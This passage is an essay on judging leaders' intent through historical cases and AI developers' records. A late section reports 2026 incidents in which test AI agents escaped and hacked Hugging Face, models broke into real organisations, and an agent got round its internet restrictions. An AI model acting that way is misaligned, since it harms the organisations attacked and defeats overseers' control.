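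Subordinates can also misjudge leaders. They rated narcissistic leaders as slightly more effective than others, with a correlation of 0.12. *Machiavellian Leader Effectiveness* (2022), a study of 153 leaders, found that Machiavellian leaders with strong political skills inspired their followers. Marbut and his co-authors found that, among longer-serving leaders, the Machiavellian ones tended to have a reputation for being ethical. An interviewer would therefore do well to ask about particular incidents, such as what happened to the last person who brought the leader bad news, and to look for people who no longer work for the leader.

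A long record of good behaviour is stronger evidence of good intent than a reference, but only for telling sincere people from those who can't control themselves. Suppose a sincere person behaves well on 98 per cent of the occasions when cheating would pay, and an impulsive cheat on 80 per cent. After ten such occasions, a spotless record is about 7.6 times as likely from the sincere person. A patient cheat waiting for a bigger prize would behave just as the sincere person does, so the record would be equally likely from either. *Is Machiavellianism Dead or Dormant* gives reason to worry about this in practice, since it describes people high in Machiavellianism as adapting to their surroundings and acting unethically only in certain situations.

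The most useful parts of a record are therefore the times when someone could have gained a lot by behaving badly and had little chance of being caught. Honesty and kindness are not evidence about recklessness, so for Carla it would be even more useful to know how she treated unwelcome results when earlier products were at stake.

Commitments that require a sacrifice can help distinguish sincere people from insincere ones when their words can't. Suppose that 80 per cent of candidates are sincere, and that 30 per cent of sincere candidates and 5 per cent of insincere ones would give an independent body the power to dismiss them. A candidate who does this is 96 per cent likely to be sincere. One who refuses is still about 75 per cent likely to be sincere, because most sincere candidates would refuse too.

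To be evidence of good intent, a sacrifice has to be large compared with what the person hopes to gain. Giving away a million dollars is a small sacrifice for somebody who expects the resulting trust to bring in a billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised to give away nearly all of his fortune and was later convicted of fraud. A commitment also has to bind the person even if they come to regret it. Sam Altman accepted a board at OpenAI that could dismiss him, but when it did, he was back within five days.

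Sacrifice is also limited as evidence of good intent, because fanatics readily make sacrifices. It is better evidence if a leader gives other people the power to stop her, because this suggests she has considered that she might be wrong. If Carla let the region's farmers veto the release, it would hardly matter whether she did so out of humility or for publicity.

### The dispute over "good people"

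Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, have argued about much of this on their online forum. After the fall of Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the movement's largest donors, and later criticism of Altman, one member wrote that the movement was bad at recognising bad people. The member thought that about 90 per cent of the movement's members and sympathetic technology executives were good people, and that people should stop inventing clever excuses for the other 10 per cent. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour, so the sensible response to repeated dishonesty is to keep the person away from power.

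Several readers thought this was unfair. Altman had never claimed to belong to the movement, and they could recall hardly anyone defending Bankman-Fried. Those who did might have misunderstood the facts rather than misjudged his character. Still, the 10 per cent figure is more alarming than the author's tone suggests. Among ten leaders drawn at random from such a population, the chance that at least one is not a good person is about 65 per cent.

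Another reader rejected the category itself, arguing that people tend to pursue power and persuade themselves that whatever brings them more of it is also good for the world. The reader didn't expect Anthropic's Dario Amodei to choose disaster knowingly for the sake of power, but thought he could easily end up choosing it anyway. The original author replied that somebody who accepted a 50 per cent chance of human extinction would be a bad person whatever he told himself. That seems a fair use of "bad", but it means judging the person by his actions rather than his motives.

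A further participant agreed that good intentions don't prevent corruption, but denied that bad incentives corrupt everybody. People differ greatly in how easily power corrupts them, and those who resist it best tend to change the incentives around them early, so that their colleagues reward the qualities they don't want to lose. The participant also thought it self-defeating to say that only incentives matter, because somebody has to be willing to set good ones. (Hume ran into much the same difficulty with the honest members of the House of Commons.)

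The experiments by DeCelles, Bendahan and their colleagues give this position some support, though none shows that anyone stays incorruptible for decades. The position does suggest watching whether a leader sets up checks on herself while she is still popular and nobody is forcing her to.

The participant guessed that about a quarter of the movement's leaders were such people, with a smaller share in its most ambitious organisations. Ambitious people tend to score higher on malevolent traits, and many leaders appoint themselves by attracting followers to a vision, so nobody screens them. The participant, when asked, couldn't think of an ambitious leader who inspired much confidence.

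## How often well-meant projects and leaders have done good

A leader whom power could not corrupt might still run projects that helped nobody. The clearest evidence on how often well-meant projects fail comes from social programmes, because hardly anyone doubts the organisers' motives and researchers have sometimes chosen the participants at random. If the participants then do no better than similar people who didn't take part, the programme failed.

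### Helping boys stay out of trouble

In 1935 Richard Cabot, a physician who taught at Harvard, began planning a programme to keep boys in the poorer parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, away from crime. He thought reformatories were useless and wanted to reach the boys earlier. Psychologists sorted 650 boys, aged 5 to 13, into 325 closely matched pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. Paid counsellors visited the chosen boys about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, sent some to summer camp and advised their families. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942.

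*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) gives the results of each follow-up. By 1948, 96 of the boys who had received help and 92 of the others had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 of the first group and 95 of the second had convictions for serious crimes. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the late 1970s, the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of the men, by then in their forties, and found that the programme seemed to have hurt them. Among those with at least one conviction, the men who had received help were more likely to have another. They were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness and to have died before the age of 35. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* adds that the men who had received help did not do better on any outcome. Yet McCord's *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) reported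 that these men tended to think the programme had helped them.

The evidence of harm is weaker than its reputation. McCord's first analysis did not use the matched pairs, though a later one did. Before the programme began, the boys who got no help were already slightly better off on 19 of 20 measures. McCord came to believe that boys at the summer camps had taught each other bad habits, but the counsellors chose who went, and they may have chosen the boys already in the most trouble.

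Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, followed the men into their eighties and nineties. Eighteen of those who had received help died before 40, compared with 14 of the others. By the end of 2017, the men who had received help were 5 per cent more likely to have died, with a margin of error from 1 per cent less likely to 11 per cent more. The researchers conclude that the earlier effect on mortality did not persist. But early deaths can't be undone, so it seems more likely that the original finding was unreliable than that the harm wore off. In either case, years of well-meant and expensive help produced no measurable benefit.

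"Scared Straight" programmes take teenagers into prisons so that inmates can frighten them out of crime. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, a systematic review, found nine trials with 946 participants, nearly all male, in eight American states. In the seven trials with usable official records of later offences, the combined results showed that a visit multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68, with a margin of error from 1.20 to 2.36. If 30 per cent of teenagers would have offended anyway, a visit would raise that to about 42 per cent. The result held when the reviewers left out the trials with the weakest methods.

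A later meta-analysis, *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2020), combined 13 studies with 1,536 participants and found no significant effect overall. It counted other outcomes related to delinquency as well as offending, which may partly explain why its result differs from Cochrane's. Whether these visits cause crime is therefore less certain than Cochrane's review implies, but neither analysis supports funding them.

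### How often programmes work

These two programmes are famous because they seemed to backfire, but programmes that fail usually have no effect at all. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the best guess about the effect of any large social programme, before anyone has measured it, is zero. He added that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find no effect. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, he later softened this view because some rigorous studies had found important benefits.

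Later counts broadly support him. GiveWell's *Social Programs That Just Don't Work* quotes a specialist's rough estimate that 75 per cent of rigorous evaluations find weak, no or negative effects. 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don’t work?* cites a more systematic survey of 90 education projects that the American government had tested in randomised trials. About 90 per cent of the projects had weak or no positive effects. Straight Talk on Evidence also looked at the 13 entire programmes set up by Congress that the federal government had tested in large randomised trials. One had sizeable benefits, another had modest ones, and the other 11 were disappointing.

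Some of these trials compared a programme with whatever help people could already get locally, so finding no effect doesn't always mean the service was worthless. Parts of the 11 disappointing programmes also seem to have worked. But nearly everyone who designs a job-training scheme or a reading course wants it to succeed, and perhaps one in four or one in ten of these programmes clearly does, so the wish to help can't explain why some succeed and others don't.

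McCord (2003) argued that we should treat social programmes, like medicines, as serious interventions with "possibly toxic effects", and test every one properly. That is good advice for a counselling scheme, but it is harder to follow when a project covers a whole country or when nobody can undo it.

### Smallpox and PEPFAR

A low success rate is compatible with a great deal of good if the successes are big enough. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) should eradicate smallpox. When the WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the WHO declared the disease extinct. If smallpox had continued to kill 2 million people a year, it would have killed nearly 100 million more by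 now. (Ordinary vaccination would probably have reduced that number, while population growth would have raised it.)

PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV and AIDS abroad, is a more recent success. President George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, when very few Africans with HIV could get antiretroviral drugs. By 2024 it was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people, and the US government credits it with saving about 26 million lives. That figure comes from a model of what would have happened without the programme, but independent evidence also points to a large effect. Bendavid and colleagues (2012) compared adult deaths in nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its work with those in 18 others. Between 2004 and 2008 the odds of dying were 16 per cent lower in the nine, which implied about 740,000 fewer deaths.

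Not everything in PEPFAR worked. For years Congress reserved a large share of its prevention money for encouraging abstinence and marital fidelity. Lo and colleagues (2016) studied surveys of nearly half a million people in 22 countries and could not find any effect on risky sexual behaviour from the $1.4 billion spent this way. The same officials ran the drug treatment and the abstinence campaigns, presumably with the same hopes for the people they served. The difference was that clinical trials had already shown that the drugs kept people alive, whereas support for the abstinence campaigns was based much more on conviction.

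The WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and abandoned worldwide eradication as a goal in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. The campaign had plenty of money and goodwill, but smallpox was easier to eradicate because it has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognise, and a single vaccination protects people for years.

Feedback also mattered in the smallpox campaign, which began by trying to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population. In 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, ran short of vaccine, so he found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. This method stopped the disease with far fewer doses, and the WHO adopted it elsewhere. The method depended on honest reports, but in some places local officials had been hiding outbreaks because they feared blame. The campaign therefore sent searchers from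 house to house and offered rewards to anyone who reported a case.

Consent separates good projects from bad ones less clearly. Cabot's counsellors were welcome, but their programme didn't work. The smallpox campaign worked, although some of its teams in South Asia in the mid-1970s broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. Consent is a reason to think a project treats people properly, and the people involved may spot dangers its organisers have missed. But participants can be wrong about whether a programme is helping them, as Cabot's boys apparently were.

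A mistake does more harm when it affects more people and is harder to reverse. A bad prison visit could harm only the teenagers who went on it, and any county could stop the visits the following week. Carla's microbe would spread across a continent in a season, and people might not be able to measure its effects clearly until a harvest failed.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958, the year of Zhdanov's proposal, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward. He wanted to turn China from a poor farming country into an industrial power within a few years, overtake Britain in steel production, and reach communism ahead of schedule. He was certainly motivated in part by national strength and his own prestige. But he also seems to have believed that hundreds of millions of peasants would soon be rich, and many officials and peasants believed it too.

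Within months the Communist Party had merged about 740,000 farming cooperatives into some 26,000 huge communes, where canteens at first let people eat as much as they liked. Tens of millions of people left the fields to smelt iron in backyard furnaces, and much of the iron was useless. The party told farmers to plough far too deeply and plant far too densely. It also had them kill sparrows, which ate insects as well as grain. The party did not first test any of these policies in a few counties and compare the results with the rest of the country.

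Officials competed to report the largest harvests. In August 1958 the *People's Daily* announced a rice yield in Hubei province of about 277 tonnes a hectare, about forty times a good modern crop. Farmers had produced such fields by moving plants from many plots into one before the inspectors arrived. The government claimed a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes that year, but the true figure was about 200 million.

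The exaggerated harvest reports turned a poor policy into a famine because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. According to statistics China published later, the harvest fell by 13 per cent between 1957 and 1959, from 195 million tonnes to 170 million, but the amount the state collected rose from 48 million tonnes to 67 million. That left the villages with 30 per cent less grain, though the state later sold them back some of what it had collected. China also exported about 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959, enough to give 20 million people 200 kilograms each.

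Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that during China's Great Famine, more people died in areas that grew more food per head. They attributed this to state grain quotas, which were based on past output and didn't adjust when harvests fell. Suppose everyone needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. One district expects to grow 300 kilograms per head, so the state plans to take 100. Another expects 220, so the state plans to take 20. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected and the quotas stay the same, the more productive district keeps 140 kilograms per head and the other keeps 156. Meng, Qian and Yared also calculated that the 1959 harvest could have prevented mass starvation if it had been shared evenly.

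### Warnings, and what Mao did with them

Mao heard about the trouble early. In late 1958 and spring 1959 he told officials to lower some targets and stop lying about yields. In April 1959 he circulated a report on food shortages in 15 provinces, and wrote in its heading that 25 million people had nothing to eat. But he had also endorsed reports that villages were hiding grain. Anyone who believed those reports could take an empty granary as proof that the grain had been hidden, and officials searched homes and beat people to make them hand over food they didn't have.

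In July 1959 the Chinese Communist Party's leaders met at Lushan, at first to correct the excesses of the Great Leap Forward. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had seen hunger in his home province. He wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements, then criticised its exaggerations and blamed the "fanaticism" of people who thought they could reach communism in one step. Mao had the letter copied for everyone at the meeting and attacked Peng as the leader of a conspiracy. Peng lost his post, and in the campaign that followed, the party labelled more than 3 million of its officials and members "right opportunists". The drive for higher targets resumed.

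After Lushan, honesty was dangerous for everyone below Mao. In Xinyang, a prefecture of about 8 million people in Henan province, perhaps a million died while officials blocked the roads and intercepted letters asking for help. When a full account reached Beijing in the autumn of 1960, Mao accepted that the policy had to change. An emergency directive that November let peasants farm private plots again, and in 1961 China began to import grain on a large scale.

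Most estimates of the number who died range from about 15 million to 45 million, and a few are higher. The lowest are based on the official population figures with little or no correction. Demographers who correct for unrecorded deaths have usually estimated between 23 and 30 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng put the total at 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter put it at no fewer than 45 million, of whom he thinks at least 2.5 million died from beatings or torture. The total depends partly on how many people would have died anyway. In a population of 650 million, lowering the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand adds about 2 million deaths to the famine over three years. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda thought the normal rate Dikötter assumed was too low for such a poor country.

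### Mistaken, reckless or knowing

The Chinese Communist Party officially concluded in 1981 that Mao and other leaders had grown smug and impatient before the Great Leap Forward and had overestimated what willpower could achieve. By this account, the famine was a mistake made by people who meant well.

Dikötter thinks that Mao knowingly let people die. His most quoted evidence is Mao's remark at a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959 that it is "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest can eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut and other scholars reply that Mao was speaking figuratively about industrial projects, half of which he wanted to cancel so that the others would get enough materials. That reading fits the subject of the meeting better, so the remark is weak evidence that Mao decided to starve anyone.

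Thomas Bernstein (2006) divided Mao's conduct during the Great Leap Forward into two phases, and his account explains more of the record than either of the other two accounts. Until the summer of 1959, Mao recognised some of the damage and tried to limit it. After the Lushan conference that summer, he put his political standing and his faith in the Leap ahead of the evidence.

In early 1958 Mao did not expect a famine, so he was at most negligent or reckless by the *Model Penal Code*'s levels of culpability. He was still at fault, because collectivisation had led to famine in the Soviet Union a generation earlier and his own colleagues had warned against rushing. By April 1959 he knew that millions were hungry, so he was reckless with their lives when he punished Peng three months later and let the quotas stand.

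By 1960 many people had already starved, so the Code's lower standard for knowing existing facts applies. Mao had plenty of reasons to suspect mass death, and he had frightened away the people who might have confirmed it. Whether he knew by that standard depends on how far he had persuaded himself that the peasants were hiding grain. The policy change in late 1960 counts against the idea that he wanted the deaths, but he could still have been willing to accept them.

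The fanaticism essay treats this famine as unintended, and Mao probably didn't set out to cause it. But if he knew about it for even part of 1960, many of the deaths belong in the same category as Ben's ruined province.

Mao became more dangerous between 1958 and 1960 because he responded badly to new evidence about the Great Leap Forward. His aims barely changed in those years, so they can't explain the difference. Observers could have predicted this better from his treatment of Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, than from his sincere hopes for the peasants. Zhou had tried to slow the economy down in 1956, and in early 1958 Mao humiliated him for it and made him criticise himself in front of the party.

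### Leaders who died in office

Perhaps any Chinese leader would have presided over something similar, given the party and the ideology behind him. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether individual rulers make a difference by studying leaders who died in office. Voters often remove a government because the economy is doing badly, so it is hard to separate cause from effect when leadership changes in the ordinary way. Deaths from heart attacks or plane crashes reduce this problem because their timing is close to random.

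Among more than a thousand national leaders between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 suitable deaths from accidents or natural causes. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The variance of these changes was 31 per cent greater than the countries' usual ups and downs would produce. They estimate that replacing a leader with one who is better by one standard deviation (roughly the difference between an average leader and one in the top sixth) adds at least 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which after ten years would make a country about 16 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

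The effect came from autocracies, where it was 2.1 points. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. The effect was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature, which is a reason to want constitutional limits as well as to care who rules. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao, in the years with data, and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died.

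Those are dramatic examples, but across all 57 leaders' deaths the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, so some countries lost a good leader and others a bad one. The change was also unrelated to how long the leader had ruled, so if power steadily corrupts people, the damage doesn't show up in this measure.

The study has limits. The researchers found no effect of leaders in the poorest countries, possibly because governments there were too weak for leaders to matter much, and each subgroup is small. Growth is also only one part of how rulers affect people, and an average of 1.7 per cent a year does not show that the period included the worst famine of the century.

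In this study, "leader quality" means anything about a leader that affects growth. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper, suggests that growth is more sensitive to the "intentions and abilities" of unconstrained leaders, but growth figures can't separate the two. Deng Xiaoping, who led the reforms after Mao's death, had supported the Great Leap as the party's general secretary. He probably wanted a rich and powerful China both times, but by 1978 he had different beliefs about how to get one.

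### Famous cases and hindsight

These cases don't show that good intentions do more good than harm, even though smallpox eradication saved more people than the Great Leap killed. People remember both because their results were enormous. Thousands of other well-meant government projects achieved little and were forgotten, and nobody knows exactly how many there were.

The 13 trials of federal programmes are better in this respect, since they include every such trial, whatever it found. Jones and Olken likewise chose leaders by how they died, not by how they had ruled. But randomised trials test programmes that governments are willing to test and whose effects researchers can measure within a few years. Their failure rate is a poor guide to something like Carla's release, and such trials couldn't measure how often a sincere person causes a catastrophe.

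Hindsight also distorts judgements of intent. People see harm as more deliberate than help, as Knobe's experiment with the company chairman suggested, and they credit a leader whose project succeeds with having meant well. If the 1958 harvest had doubled, historians might describe Mao's treatment of Zhou as firm.

In a speech in January 2003, George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, a program to fight AIDS abroad, and also set out the case against Saddam Hussein, telling Iraqis that the day his government was removed would be the day of their liberation. The invasion began seven weeks later, and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years that followed. People who admire PEPFAR tend to call it compassionate, while people who condemn the war tend to doubt that compassion had anything to do with it. Both groups may be right, but they can't establish Bush's motives from the outcomes,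 and he could have been equally sincere about both policies.

Evidence from before the outcome is safer, such as Peng's letter or the minutes of the meetings where Mao turned on Zhou. A fair test of good intent would list rulers' projects as they began, note what each ruler wanted and how he treated his critics, and count the results decades later. Historians have tended to collect such details only for the projects that ended memorably.

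## What AI developers and their funders intended and did

The founders of the leading AI companies wrote down what they wanted before anyone knew how their projects would turn out, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many of their emails public. That makes AI a better test of good intent than most historical cases. The emails aren't a neutral sample, though, because OpenAI (2024) selected and published some of them while Musk was suing it. Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity, and OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

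### What the founders feared and hoped

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They hoped to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Hassabis planned to reach artificial general intelligence first and then use Google's lead to make it safe. Kokotajlo says OpenAI's founders wrecked this plan because they didn't trust Hassabis with so much power.

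The emails support what Kokotajlo says about distrust. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be persuaded to stop developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes all three messages. PC Gamer describes Hassabis as a huge theme of the trial documents, but those documents mostly record his rivals' fears, which are poor evidence that he wanted to rule the world.

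Testifying in April 2026, Musk gave a more personal account of OpenAI's origin. He said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had once called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015, and that there was "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to fear one another. While they were negotiating the terms of a commercial company, Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own most of its shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that his influence would soon fall to about a quarter as the board grew. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that the structure gave him a path to absolute control of AGI, whatever he currently intended. Musk feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and they thought it was a bad idea to build a company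 that could let Musk become a dictator himself.

In their letter, they also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed. They admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean for the world, because doing so seemed arrogant, and that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced them. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. The letter is a good example of reasoning about limits, because its argument holds even if Musk was sincere about not wanting control.

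Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, which are expensive to build. Dario Amodei has said he left OpenAI because arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive. He hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would copy good safety practices.

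According to OpenAI, Musk started xAI in March 2023. That same month he signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. In April he told an interviewer that he wanted to build a truth-seeking AI, which he thought would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. He later said that he had been reluctant to build AI but had concluded that his only choice was to be a spectator or a participant.

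### Whether distrust made the race worse

Critics argue that people kept founding new AI companies because they feared a rival would gain control. The evidence is strong for OpenAI, whose founders gave this reason at the time, and fairly strong for xAI. It is weaker for Anthropic, whose founders complained more about how OpenAI was developing AI than about who might use it to rule the world.

The newcomers probably also brought powerful AI closer. Google had a conversational AI system before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had kept it from the general public. It released its own chatbot within four months of ChatGPT. Hassabis told The Guardian in 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer. Nobody knows how much longer it would have stayed there, since Google's researchers had already published the design on which modern language models depend.

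Defenders reply that developers who worry about safety have improved research, norms and policy. They have a good case on research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Anthropic has since done much of the best-known work on how language models represent ideas internally. But the 2017 method, which made AI models better behaved, also made the AI race more profitable by helping to make ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell.

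The evidence that one developer's example can improve industry norms is mixed. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within nine months, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. This roughly matches Amodei's prediction of a race to the top. But Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause in cases where a close competitor wouldn't, so companies may have been readiest to copy such promises while the promises required little of them.

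The companies have disagreed on policy. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that their project would "aggressively support all regulation". In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic asked for amendments, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, which is closer to Altman's 2015 promise.

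These companies probably made AI safer than equally advanced systems built by less worried people would have been. Whether they made the world safer depends on how many years of preparation the world lost because of them, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### What the leaders knew

No court has decided whether building frontier AI is reckless in the criminal sense, but the *Model Penal Code*'s conditions are a useful way to organise the moral argument. A reckless person has to be aware of the risk, and the leaders of these companies have described it repeatedly:

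- In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said it might be 5 per cent or 50, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.
- In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.
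- In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, including deliberate misuse. He repeated the higher figure in September 2025.
- In April 2026 Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", as Fortune reports.

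The private emails are evidence against the suspicion that such warnings are advertising, meant to impress people with a product powerful enough to end the world. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to his co-founders, to whom he had nothing to sell, that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. However, he also argued that the "moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool, so he was thinking about reputation even in private.

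A leader might have believed in the danger in 2015 and stopped since. He would then be negligent at worst, like Carla after she talks herself out of her worries. *A tale of two Sams*, which its author describes as a hastily written polemic, accuses Altman of having no serious concern about the extinction risks he imposes on everyone. If he were unconcerned because he thought the risks were imaginary, that would count against calling him reckless. The accusation fits better if it means that he sees the danger but gives it too little weight. An outsider can't easily establish either claim.

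When xAI presented a new model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it happen. Such curiosity is neither malice nor altruism, and it would do little to justify putting other people at risk.

The risk also has to be substantial. Carla's one in twenty risk was to a region's harvest. A 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe for civilisation is both more likely and more serious, so AI easily meets this condition if the leaders' figures are roughly right. But those figures cover AI as a whole, including misuse and other companies' mistakes. To judge one developer, we need to know how much its own work adds to the risk.

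### Whether the risk is justified

Altman argued in 2015 that somebody would build this technology anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. This is still the most common defence of building it. If the argument is right, a company that stays out doesn't prevent the danger and may increase it.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 25 per cent if a company stays out of the AI race. If its good influence would lower the risk to 24 per cent, joining saves 80 million lives in expectation, out of a population of 8 billion. If joining makes everyone hurry and raises the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it causes 8 million deaths in expectation. A developer's share of the danger may be far smaller because others would build AI anyway, but that share can still amount to far more expected deaths than any ordinary industrial accident causes.

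The expected benefits of AI might outweigh a small added risk of extinction. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. Suppose that it would eventually prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the current total, and that one company's work brings it forward by a month. The company would then save about 1.7 million lives, which could justify adding about a fiftieth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction. If it adds more, the expected deaths exceed the lives saved, even without counting future generations. Nobody can measure so small a change in the risk, so this defence is hard to establish or refute.

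William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, thinks people in this position shouldn't rely on such calculations, because their picture of the world may be wrong and the people around them may have influenced them without their noticing. He suggests asking what rules would be good for everybody in a similar situation. If five companies each sincerely believe they are the safest, all five could justify racing under a rule that allows the safest company to race.

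Saunders would allow a developer to impose a serious risk on others only with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times the harms wouldn't be enough, but benefits ten times the harms might be, if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't off by a factor of ten. People without a stake in the project would have to review the case. He thinks even a one in a thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test, and Amodei's lower figure is a hundred times that.

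He also wants racers to check that they are really in a race, try negotiating, and write down when they would stop. OpenAI's founders were poor at checking. Musk wrote in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant beside Google, without a dramatic change, at 0 per cent. The forecast wasn't strictly wrong, since OpenAI did raise far more money afterwards, but an exaggerated fear of losing makes a risky shortcut look justified.

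OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. This clause seemed mostly unrealistic to Saunders. According to him, a first draft of OpenAI's later rules on dangerous models didn't mention whether the company would release a model in its most severe risk category. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI added a commitment not to release such a model unless it could first reduce the risk, though the chief executive still had the final decision.

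### The break-ins of 2026

By 2026 the companies had real incidents to react to as well as forecasts. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped and broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, dating back to April, that it had set up incorrectly.

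Nobody at either company seems to have wanted the intrusions, so neither company acted maliciously. Anthropic's faulty tests look more like negligence than recklessness, unless somebody knew the models could reach real systems and continued anyway. OpenAI knew it was testing systems for dangerous abilities, but whether it knowingly accepted too high a risk of escape depends on how secure its staff believed the barriers were. A court may examine that question in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

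The companies' next actions are more informative, because by August they could not claim to be unaware. OpenAI announced that it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access. The company stopped that run, then announced a much broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. A week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

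This record can support either side. OpenAI shelved its next product while competitors were releasing theirs, which a company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do, and each of its pauses was broader than the last. But the September escape came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the first repairs were not enough. Saunders had warned about this in general terms. He considers it unacceptable, when the stakes are catastrophic, to patch one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because the developer then doesn't know how many similar problems remain.

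### Whether the charge of recklessness is fair

The Code's last condition is that running the risk must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. Developers can answer that they test their models more thoroughly than the law requires and that nearly every competitor behaves in the same way. Common practice isn't a complete defence, however. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to take sensible precautions. (The case concerned civil negligence, but it would be odd if people could make a gamble with everyone's lives respectable just by taking it together.)

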